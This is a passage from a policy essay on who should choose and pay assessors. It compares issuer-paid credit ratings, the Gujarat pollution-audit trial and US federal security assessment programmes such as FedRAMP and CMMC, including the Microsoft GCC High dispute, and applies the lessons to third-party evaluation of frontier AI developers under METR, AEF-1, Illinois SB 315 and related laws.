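Many people who know these arguments still defend payment by the assessed party. One of their reasons is that an assessor has to protect its reputation, because owners have no reason to buy reports that readers don't trust. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) compares ratings that issuers pay for with ratings funded by investors or governments, and concludes that the issuer-paid ones give a stronger and less biased signal despite the conflict of interest. Its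 evidence includes the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, among which those with higher ratings still defaulted less often over ten years.

This point favours the agencies, but it concerns only the order of the ratings. If an agency rated every bond one step too high, the safer bonds would still come out on top. Jiang and colleagues found a change in the level of ratings, which can happen even when the order is correct. The level also matters more for most decisions about AI. The order may be enough for a company choosing between two models, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it is safe enough.

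Reputation did have some value in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, and they accept that a market with a few large, visible firms may give better incentives. But enough plants valued auditors known for leniency to corrupt the system. If other clients are looking for a lenient assessor, exposure costs the assessor far less than the $1 million in the example. Large firms have also failed despite having a great reputation to lose. Before it failed at Enron, Arthur Andersen audited Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Moore and colleagues report that US regulators found Andersen had conspired to hide the true figures.

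In 2006 the accounting scholar Nelson argued for a more cautious version of the reputation argument, which was to trust the profession for now and gather more data before changing anything. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Neither side then had a field experiment like the one in Gujarat. The Gujarat results favour reform, at least in markets where the assessed party has as much control over the assessor as the plants did.

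A long relationship with a company may make an assessor more lenient, even if, as defenders also say, an assessor who works for the owner knows the system better. If better knowledge were the main effect, familiar assessors should be more accurate. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency got better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds. Short and colleagues found that factory audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when one of their members had audited the same factory before.

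Expertise is still valuable. In the same study, auditors who had taken more training courses reported more violations, as did those with longer experience, up to a point. An assessor can gain this expertise without depending on one client. Where a system takes months to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, which would preserve some of the benefit of familiarity. The owner should then have no say in whether the assignment continues.

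The hardest objection to answer is that someone has to pay, and whoever does will have interests of their own. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020), an unpublished draft, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. Capital rules make highly rated bonds cheaper for some investors to hold, so those who want a high yield benefit from a generous rating. An AI company's customers could likewise want a generous assessment if, for example, it let them use a powerful model with fewer precautions.

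Having the user pay instead of the owner can therefore replace one bias with another. The Gujarat reform avoided this by fixing the fee in advance and preventing anyone with an interest in the result from choosing the auditor. Owners could pay into a pool that funds assessments, just as companies already pay for some US federal security assessments, as long as the money doesn't depend on the findings. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the gross cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300. Moore and colleagues concede that removing every conflict of interest would cost far too much, which is a good reason to start with those that give the owner the most control, such as the power to replace a critical assessor.

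### How far the findings apply to AI

The studies found bias in the same direction in three very different markets, and it would be surprising if AI were an exception. Their numbers are harder to apply to AI. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks and with the same technology, and the law set a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in its field. If one assessor found the risk from a model very low and another found it moderate, the disagreement would not show that either was lenient.

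This weakens back-checks considerably. In the invented example, suppose only a quarter of the second checks could show whether the original report was too mild. The chance of exposure then falls from 10% to 2.5%, below the 3% threshold, so the firm gains $5,000 from leniency even when a pool pays it and an outside body assigns its work.

A second team could fairly back-check some parts of an AI assessment. It could rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of the model, rescore some transcripts without seeing the original scores, or check the logs to see whether the reported tests took place. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which shows that simple checks can find real mistakes. But the overall judgement of risk would remain open to interpretation, and Moore and colleagues would expect bias to do the most harm there. For that judgement, checking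 can't make up for letting the developer choose and pay the assessor.

Random assignment also needs enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to join the reform than it had work for. The engineering colleges that checked their audits never competed with them for the same plants. But few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. If an official had four to choose from, one might advise the developer, another might have just hired three of its former staff, and a third might lack the skills to assess the risk in question. The fourth would get the job, and its back-checkers would probably be its competitors. They might be too harsh on a rival, or too gentle because the rival will check their own work next year.

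A pool of money would change little for assessors that charge no fee, such as METR, unless the body running it could also require developers to give access to the assessors it sends.

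## How US federal agencies commission security assessments

US federal agencies have commissioned security assessments of computer systems for more than twenty years. In some programmes, but not all, the system owner picks and pays the assessor. Much of this work goes back to the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of 2002. Schoemaker (2024) explains in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that the law required agencies to run security programmes, mandated reports and evaluations of them, and made NIST responsible for the technical standards. Congress largely replaced it in 2014 with another law abbreviated FISMA.

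FISMA requires a yearly evaluation of each agency's whole security programme. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, an agency also has each system's safeguards tested before an official allows the system to run. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services, which companies provide to agencies over the internet. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that hold sensitive information for the Defense Department.

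| Question | FISMA evaluation | Risk Management Framework | FedRAMP | CMMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | The agency or its inspector general | The agency, but the authorizing official decides how independent the assessor must be | The cloud company, from assessors that FedRAMP recognises | The contractor, from certified firms |
| Who pays? | The agency | The agency | The cloud company | The contractor |
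| Who receives the results? | The agency, its inspector general and usually the public | The authorizing official | The cloud company, FedRAMP and agencies that use the service | The contractor and the Defense Department |
| Who checks the assessor? | The inspector general | The authorizing official | An accreditation body and FedRAMP | The Defense Department |

### Assessments of agencies' own systems

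The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, hired and paid the accounting firm KPMG to carry out its evaluation for fiscal year 2025. According to KPMG's *Independent Performance Audit* (2025), GSA's inspector general monitored the work to make sure it met professional standards and the terms of the contract. An inspector general works inside an agency but is independent of its managers, including those under review.

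An independent auditor found that the Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten security domains in fiscal 2025. FedScoop reported that the agency's inspector general relayed the auditor's finding that the agency had written policies but had not consistently put them into practice. An assessor who only read the policies would have missed this. The case shows that an auditor can publicly give an agency a failing assessment under this arrangement, though it doesn't show that other reports are accurate.

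A FISMA evaluation grades a whole agency, so it can't examine every system closely. Agencies assess individual systems under the Risk Management Framework. The agency first rates the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a security breach could do. It then chooses safeguards to match and describes them in a security plan. An assessor tests the safeguards and writes a security assessment report, and the agency makes a plan to fix the weaknesses. The authorizing official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This official also decides how independent the assessor must be, and so has some control over the report's quality from the start.

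That only helps if the report includes what the assessor found. For GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), auditors examined the paperwork for ten systems at four agencies. They chose 24 important safeguards and checked whether each assessment report summarised the tests of those that the agency was responsible for. Only three of the ten reports did so in full, and the report on one GSA system left out the results for 17 safeguards. Those safeguards may have been tested and found to work, but an official who relied on the report could not have known.

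GAO also found gaps in the authorizing officials' own work. For five of the systems, the agencies could not fully show that the authorizing official had reviewed and approved the current security plan. The US Agency for International Development had no valid authorization for part of the time its system was running. GAO's sample was too small to represent the whole government, and the Environmental Protection Agency, one of the four agencies, generally disagreed with the recommendations. But the findings show a weakness in giving so much responsibility to one official. An inattentive official may miss a poor assessment, and nobody else in the ordinary process is responsible for catching it.

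### How FedRAMP works

Before the government set up FedRAMP in 2011, each agency that wanted a cloud service had to vet it separately. Under FedRAMP's usual process, a cloud company hires an accredited assessor to test its service against the federal requirements. An interested agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service. FedRAMP's staff then review the documents, and if they approve, other agencies can rely on the same work. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that 24 large agencies were using 1,478 FedRAMP authorisations by April 2023, and that FedRAMP had authorised 300 services.

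Reusing one assessment saves agencies a great deal of work, but it also removes a check on the assessor, because a lenient report is likely to stand out only when there are others to compare it with. The studies of bond ratings and factory audits suggest that when the assessed party pays the assessor, this does less harm if someone else is checking the work. A programme that cuts out repeated assessments therefore needs to supervise its assessors more closely.

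FedRAMP discourages agencies from adding their own checks. Its *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of its new rules, bars agencies from imposing extra security requirements on a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. Agencies may still ask general questions about the evidence.

The current rules, which date from June 2026, change much of the vocabulary, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. FedRAMP now gives a "certification" instead of an "authorization", to avoid confusion with an agency's own decision to use a service, and it calls a third-party assessment organisation an "independent assessor". Cloud companies can seek certification through the new 20x route, which relies more on measurable evidence, or through the older Rev5 route. In *Time for a Change*, Crowell & Moring expects Rev5 status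 to end by the end of 2028.

Cloud companies still choose and pay their assessors, but FedRAMP decides which assessors they can choose from. To stay on the list, under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) put into effect in July, an assessor must:

- hold accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, which inspects it every year and reassesses it fully at least every two years;
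- complete at least two assessments every two years;
- submit assessments that are "not influenced by provider demands", and meet standards for accuracy, completeness and timeliness;
- wait two years after advising a company on a service before assessing that service, unless FedRAMP makes an exception;
- produce a plan to correct its faults when FedRAMP demands one.

FedRAMP can revoke an assessor's recognition, and an assessor that loses it twice can't get it back. If an assessor takes more than 75 days to fix problems the accreditation body has found, FedRAMP marks it as "in remediation" in its online marketplace, where customers can see the label. LexBlog's *Reassessed FedRAMP Releases Revised Obligations and Standards for Cybersecurity Assessors* (2023) describes earlier rules that already allowed FedRAMP to demand corrective action and revoke accreditation, and required an assessor under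 review to tell everyone concerned.

The two-year wait addresses what GAO calls self-review. But FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lets a cloud company take advice from its assessor during the assessment, about its security and how it tests and reports on that security, unless the advice is likely to compromise the assessor's objectivity. An assessor might suggest a better way to monitor logins and then have to judge whether it works. Such advice may make the service safer, and forbidding an expert from mentioning an obvious improvement would be odd. It still gives the assessor a small stake in the result, and the rule largely leaves the company to judge when advice is likely to compromise the assessor's objectivity.

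Under FedRAMP's newer form of certification, the assessor no longer has to write a separate report. Instead, the cloud company puts the assessor's summaries into its own documents, and FedRAMP requires the assessor to verify that the company has not changed their meaning. The summaries must cover failures and disputed points as well as successes. This arrangement is convenient for readers because it keeps the findings next to the evidence. But readers now get the findings from the company being assessed, and they depend on the assessor, which the company pays, to object if the company distorts them. Having the assessor also send a copy directly to FedRAMP would add a safeguard for little extra effort.

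The law has moved the other way, giving the government more responsibility. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that Congress no longer expects the programme to rely on third-party assessors by default. FedRAMP may use them to analyse and attest to a company's security documents, but it must itself assess the security of the service before granting the newer form of certification. On the older route, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, agencies in most cases still rely on the assessor to make complete recommendations and to oversee the assessment on their behalf. Those agencies are therefore leaving oversight to a firm that the cloud company pays.

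### Why the Defense Department stopped relying on self-assessment

Defense Department contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information. At first, the department only required them to attest that their systems were secure. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of the required safeguards, including some of the most basic. Schoemaker describes the three levels of assessment that the department then created. A contractor's self-assessment provided low confidence, a review of its security plan and an interview by the department provided medium confidence, and an on-site inspection provided high confidence.

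Nine contractors are too few to show how common the problem was, but later evidence suggests that it was widespread. A 2022 department report on audits of 117 suppliers found hundreds of unmet security requirements. That could be as few as two or three per company, so the total is little guide to how bad the typical supplier was. In a survey of 300 defence suppliers the same year, 70% said they complied, based on self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. A survey is weaker evidence than an inspection, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would leave many companies overrating themselves.

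The department responded with CMMC, which in its original version would have required most contractors to pass an outside audit before they could bid for a contract. Contractors objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected to private auditors deciding who is qualified to bid, which he considered the government's job. After receiving 850 public comments, the department planned to cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085 and to supervise the auditors more closely.

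Under the draft rule that Schoemaker analysed in May 2024, a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000. For the roughly 80,000 companies that handle the more sensitive information, the difference adds up to about $1.8 billion a year. These figures exclude the safeguards themselves, which may cost more than the assessment for a company that has been overrating its security.

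The audit figures are strong evidence against self-assessment, but they don't show that an assessor hired by the contractor would do much better. The auditors who checked contractors' claims in 2019 and 2022 were not chosen by the contractors, whereas CMMC mostly replaces those claims with findings by assessors the contractors choose. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to expect that this would close only part of the gap between contractors' claims and auditors' findings. The Defense Department could close more of it through its supervision of the certified assessors, for example by having its own inspectors repeat a random sample of the assessments.

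The department already has a few people who could check the private assessors' work. It decided that it was unrealistic to expect every office to have staff who could assess complicated security measures, so it gave the job to one agency, which set up a specialised assessment centre. A centre of this kind could do the checking even if it is far too small to replace the private assessors.

### The review of Microsoft's government cloud

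The best-documented dispute over a FedRAMP assessment concerns Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's email and office services for government bodies and contractors that handle sensitive data. In 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, published an investigation of the dispute based on internal memos, emails and minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

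Microsoft hired two firms in turn, Coalfire and Kratos, to assess GCC High. The Justice Department carried out its own evaluation, authorised the service in early 2020 and began to use it. In April 2020 the service reached FedRAMP for the last stage of review. FedRAMP's staff soon noticed they had no diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers, and asked for them. They were still asking more than three years later, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings. In October 2023 FedRAMP told Microsoft that it was ending the review and that the company would have to start again.

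According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both assessors privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP encouraged assessors to pass on concerns they did not want to raise with their clients or put in their official reports. People who worked with the programme told ProPublica that this back channel revealed security problems the government might otherwise never have heard about, but conceded that it undermined the point of having independent assessors.

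FedRAMP evidently thought that some assessors would tell it things through this channel that they would not write down for a paying client. But a private warning does not help an agency that reads only the official report. For instance, an official at another department deciding whether to adopt GCC High would have seen an assessment that recommended the service, with no sign that the assessor had doubts.

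Kratos denies this account, stands by its assessment and "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. It says that Microsoft supplied all the diagrams FedRAMP's rules required, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration, not a back channel. Coalfire declined to respond. The claim about the private admissions comes from one unnamed person, so it is much weaker evidence than the written record of FedRAMP's dissatisfaction.

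FedRAMP placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have led to the loss of its accreditation, because it thought the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. The penalty came after the assessment, however, and did not give FedRAMP the information about encryption that it wanted.

Microsoft told ProPublica it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, had fixed problems "where possible", and had always responded to requests from Kratos and FedRAMP. It said it knew of no back channel and saw no need for one. John Bergin, the company's main contact with the government on the matter, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". He also argued that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should accept their answers or take up its complaints with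 them.

Bergin's second argument has some force. If FedRAMP accredits a firm and then repeats the firm's work, the company has paid for an assessment that settles very little. But accreditation shows only that an assessor is competent in general, not that it got enough information in a particular case. FedRAMP was also checking the firm's work, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat checked the auditors, and that check would be worthless if FedRAMP had to accept the firm's findings.

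Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied diagrams with the same level of detail. The dispute also appears to have been about more than the diagrams. In 2024 FedRAMP restarted the review with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence from Microsoft. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High, Exchange Online and Teams, but it found basic problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It concluded that there was "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says that FedRAMP never sent it this feedback.

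FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. Agencies had been free to use the service during the review, and by then so many did that a refusal would have disrupted their work. FedRAMP attached conditions and warned in a cover report that the service carried unknown risks. Microsoft says it has met the conditions.

GCC High therefore allows a rough comparison of owner-commissioned and separately commissioned assessments of the same system. An assessor that Microsoft chose and paid recommended the service, while two government teams it had not chosen found that they couldn't judge whether it was secure. The studies of auditors would lead us to expect a difference in this direction. But this is a single case, which reporters chose because something had gone wrong, and the government teams may have applied a stricter standard than the assessor. It also can't show how often FedRAMP's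 reviewers agree with the assessors.

The Justice Department's role complicates the comparison further, because its evaluation was also favourable even though Microsoft didn't pay it. But once the department had installed GCC High, it had its own reasons to want FedRAMP's approval. Changing to another service would have been costly, and Melinda Rogers, the official who had authorised GCC High, could have been blamed if hackers had broken into a service that FedRAMP had refused to approve. At a meeting in December 2023, she sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there. Rogers, whom Microsoft hired in 2025, defended the department's evaluation as rigorous in a statement that the company supplied. Microsoft said that there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the decisions about GCC High.

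An agency that already depends on a product is not a neutral judge of it, whoever pays for the assessment. The same could be true of a ministry that has built its services around one company's AI model. Such a body would be safer commissioning the assessment before it starts using the system, when a bad result would still be easy to act on.

GSA, responding on behalf of FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. It did not answer the questions about back channels, but said that the correct process is for an assessor to report a problem in a formal finding so that the company can fix it. GSA also said that FedRAMP has strengthened its oversight since 2020. The research on unconscious bias is a reason to doubt GSA's claim about conflicts of interest, because ethical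 rules do little about a bias that auditors don't notice.

### What each arrangement buys and costs

Letting companies pay for assessments saves the government a lot of money. In GAO's 2024 study, eight cloud companies estimated that pursuing a FedRAMP authorization had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. One estimated that its assessor alone had cost about $367,000. The agencies that sponsored services estimated their own costs at $12,000 to $706,000 per service, with nearly all estimates between $69,000 and $400,000. GAO warned that the companies and agencies had counted different things, so the figures support only rough comparisons.

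The saving depends only on who pays the assessor, though. Cloud companies could pay the same fees to FedRAMP, which could then assign an assessor from its list, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The companies would lose some control over price and timing, and they would be unable to switch if FedRAMP assigned them a poor assessor. That worry is reasonable, since some companies in GAO's study said that assessors did not always understand the FedRAMP process and interpreted its requirements inconsistently.

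One company told GAO that it was hard to find an assessor "that aligned with their priorities and budget". The company may simply have found good assessors expensive, or it may have wanted a lenient reading of the rules. FedRAMP has no easy way to tell which as long as companies choose their own assessors. In 2023, FedRAMP updated the training that assessors must complete before they take part in assessments, and planned to start checking whether they used qualified staff. These measures address incompetence, but they would do little to stop a skilled assessor from being lenient in order to be hired again.

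Private assessors also bring expertise and speed. A company can hire one when it is ready instead of waiting for a government team, and FedRAMP's small staff have long struggled to keep up with demand. An official at the programme told the GSA Office of Inspector General that it faced outside pressure to work faster while keeping up its standards. Since then, the Trump administration has cut the programme's staff and budget. ProPublica reported that roughly two dozen employees remain, with an annual budget of $10 million. Former staff described the programme as little more than a rubber stamp. GSA said its role is to make sure agencies have enough information to decide whether a service is secure enough, not to make that decision itself.

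This division of labour is defensible if agencies read what they receive, but many lack the staff for a thorough review. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*, GAO recently recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully carry out their continuous monitoring of cloud services, which includes reviewing the documents that providers send them. If neither FedRAMP nor the agencies examine an assessment closely, the government is relying mainly on the provider and the assessor that the provider pays.

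Even a diligent assessor can only judge what the system's owner reveals. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee over the security of the company's cloud platform. Prosecutors allege that she hid the platform's deficiencies from assessors and told others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government's attention. The threat of prosecution may discourage owners from lying outright to assessors, but it does little to make owners answer promptly and fully, or to keep assessors asking questions.

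All four arrangements measure a system or an agency against a list of requirements. A list lets different assessors cover the same ground, and it gives an assessor something to point to when the owner objects to a finding. But any of the four can turn into a checklist exercise, in which the assessor confirms only that a document exists. FedRAMP's 2026 rules try to prevent this by requiring assessors to test whether a safeguard has the intended effect. FedRAMP also tells them to look at the underlying code where appropriate instead of simply reviewing documents or screenshots.

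But under the same rules, assessors must check every requirement that applies to a service. FedRAMP acknowledges that this adds hundreds of items to an assessment, but says most of them should be quick and simple. An assessor checking that many items for a fixed fee will be tempted to rush the difficult ones. FedRAMP could reduce this temptation by asking assessors to report how much time they spent on the few safeguards that matter most.

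Schoemaker draws on this history to recommend that the government use private auditors for AI systems only where the risk justifies the cost, and that it keep the final decision on approval. He thinks FedRAMP's model suits AI because an assessor can examine a single product instead of a whole company. GCC High makes the recommendation look harder to carry out than it did in 2024. The government kept the final decision and its reviewers found the assessments inadequate, but they still approved the service because agencies had come to depend on it over almost five years.

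## Choosing and paying assessors of frontier AI models

FedRAMP lets a cloud company choose its own assessor, but only from a list that the government controls. Developers of frontier models have had no such list, and until recently they had no obligation to use an assessor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes the developers' safety policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". The developer therefore decides whether an outside assessment takes place and who carries it out. New laws in Europe and the United States require or encourage assessments, but most still let the developer pick the assessor.

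### Who pays now

METR takes no fees from developers. The donors it lists include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR has enough sources of money that it could probably lose any one of them and keep operating. A developer that receives a harsh report might still ask whether METR is biased, because its stated mission of helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes probably attracts donors and staff who already think such mistakes are likely.

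METR also relies on developers for free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes resources that evaluators control for the whole funded period from those that a provider can withdraw at will. It therefore treats a charitable grant as the evaluator's own and a company's credits as only partly so. A foundation may decline to renew METR's grant next year, but a developer could stop providing free tokens in the middle of a study unless it has promised not to.

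Adan and colleagues applied their test of independence to twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access they needed never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability to repeat and sustain the work. The sample is also small, and none of the projects assessed a frontier developer's safety practices.

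METR could ask its donors for enough money to buy tokens at the public price. It would then no longer rely on free tokens from developers to test released models, but it would still need developers to give it access to unreleased ones. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with developers. METR was most independent in the other three, which cover DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download and run without going through the developer.

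Commercial evaluators usually work under a paid contract, as Accenture does for Anthropic, and depend on the developer for the next one. But the contract can also help the assessor by fixing the level of access, the deadline and the number of staff, which an assessor without a contract may find hard to demand. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said in its early years that it wanted "formal arrangements and access commitments" with developers but did not yet have them.

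Developers can keep control of a commercial assessment even when the government is involved. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement between the company and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers can have Scale test their models and then "choose whether to share the results" with the institute. The arrangement may produce better tests, but developers can withhold unfavorable results from the government.

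Government-funded institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, don't need fees from developers. They depend on ministers for their budgets and, where no law compels access, on developers for access to models. Smaller institutes may also depend on larger ones. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute went from labelling data to designing tasks about fraud and phishing, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. They caution that this doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

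### Rules on shares, gifts and disclosure

Evaluators have written rules for themselves while they wait for lawmakers. The best known is AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first-named author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, and METR's *Careers* says METR contributed to it. The people who wrote it therefore know what developers resist in practice. They also have to work under it, which may have discouraged them from setting conditions their own organisations could not meet.

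As Adan and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation:

- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended questions to the model and ideally a view of its inner workings;
- enough computing power to explore unexpected results and repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

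These conditions are mostly about the work, but they also limit the influence a developer gains by paying for it. A developer that accepts them can still choose a sympathetic firm, but it can't tell the firm what to leave out.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that AEF-1 also bars people from taking part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly hold equity in the company being evaluated. The rule is clear and easy to check. As reported, though, it doesn't cover indirect holdings, such as a stake in a fund that has invested in the developer, or shares in a rival, which would give an evaluator a reason to be too harsh.

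Kalkar and colleagues would also bar an AI assessor from selling advice or repairs to a developer it assesses. They follow the reasoning of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit because those services could be worth more than the audit. Their rule is stricter than FedRAMP's, which allows some advice during an assessment.

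Under its conflict-of-interest policy, as METR summarises it, METR undertakes to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. It also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This is a sensible precaution, since a wealthy engineer's gift could otherwise replace the fee that METR refuses. But the donation rule, as stated, covers only employees. Someone who owns a large stake in a developer but has never worked there could still donate, so the duty to disclose would have to cover such a gift.

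Brundage and colleagues would require all auditors of frontier AI to disclose their financial relationships. The research on unconscious bias suggests that disclosure won't make an assessor less lenient, but readers need to know about a conflict before they can allow for it.

FrontierMath shows what can happen without such a rule. Epoch AI, a research institute, published this set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the work and could see a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to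 do so. It has since disclosed OpenAI's funding and access when describing the benchmark, and has kept a set of problems that OpenAI can't see.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, and a benchmark is not an assessment of a company. But Epoch had agreed to confidentiality before there was anything to disclose, so its good intentions were of little use when the question of disclosure arose. An assessor with a strict disclosure policy should therefore make sure its contract with the developer allows it to follow that policy.

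### What the law requires

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree in Appendix 3.5 to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The developer therefore has to find the evaluators and, unless they work unpaid, pay them.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the House had passed by 110 votes to none. The Act made Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the audits begin in 2028. The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million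 in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Section 10(d) requires these developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section. The auditor therefore checks compliance partly against a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the developer writes itself and must publish.

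The word "retain" means that the developer both chooses and pays the auditor. But Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. An auditor that the developer hires every year is not financially independent in the ordinary sense. The phrase could rule out shareholdings, or a firm that earns most of its income from one developer. Kalkar and colleagues list no authority under the Act that approves auditors in advance, so at first the developer will probably decide whether an auditor qualifies.

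California took almost the opposite approach in September 2026. Under Senate Bill 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate "independent verification organizations" that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. Organisations that want this status must obtain it by 2028, but the law doesn't require any developer to use one. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration identifies auditors to buyers but doesn't certify their competence. A developer could choose a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, which would be mildly reassuring, but neither law requires it to.

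The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so in practice each company can still choose and pay its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues see it as endorsing self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification.

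| Instrument | Does a developer have to be assessed? | Who selects the assessor? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 (2025) | Yes, if it has signed the code | The developer | The developer, unless the evaluator charges nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, every year, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 (2026) | No | The developer, if it wants a designated body | Private agreement |
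| California AB 1405 (registration by 2029) | No | The law only registers auditors | The law only registers auditors |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Only by voluntary promise | In practice, the developer | In practice, the developer |

Other American schemes are smaller or unfinished. A Connecticut pilot will let the state approve up to five bodies, and a company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in a civil case. This gives companies a reason to take part, but it also increases their incentive to choose a body that will pass them. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to have organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. If it passed, it might replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process through which Illinois can accept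 equivalent or stricter federal audit rules.

A separate federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without such protection, a developer could respond to a harsh report with an expensive lawsuit. But the protection would also cover assessors whose reports were carelessly lenient, which would make leniency less risky. Protecting assessors only from claims by the assessed company would keep most of the benefit without that drawback.

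### Separating the money from the choice

None of the five instruments in the table stops a developer from choosing its own assessor. The simplest way to prevent this would be to have a regulator appoint the assessor while the developer goes on paying. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has roughly this power over financial firms. It can require a "skilled person" to review a firm, and the firm pays whether it or the authority appoints the reviewer. An AI regulator could appoint assessors for important assessments and let developers choose them for routine ones. It would need enough expertise to choose well, but much less than it would need to do the assessments itself.

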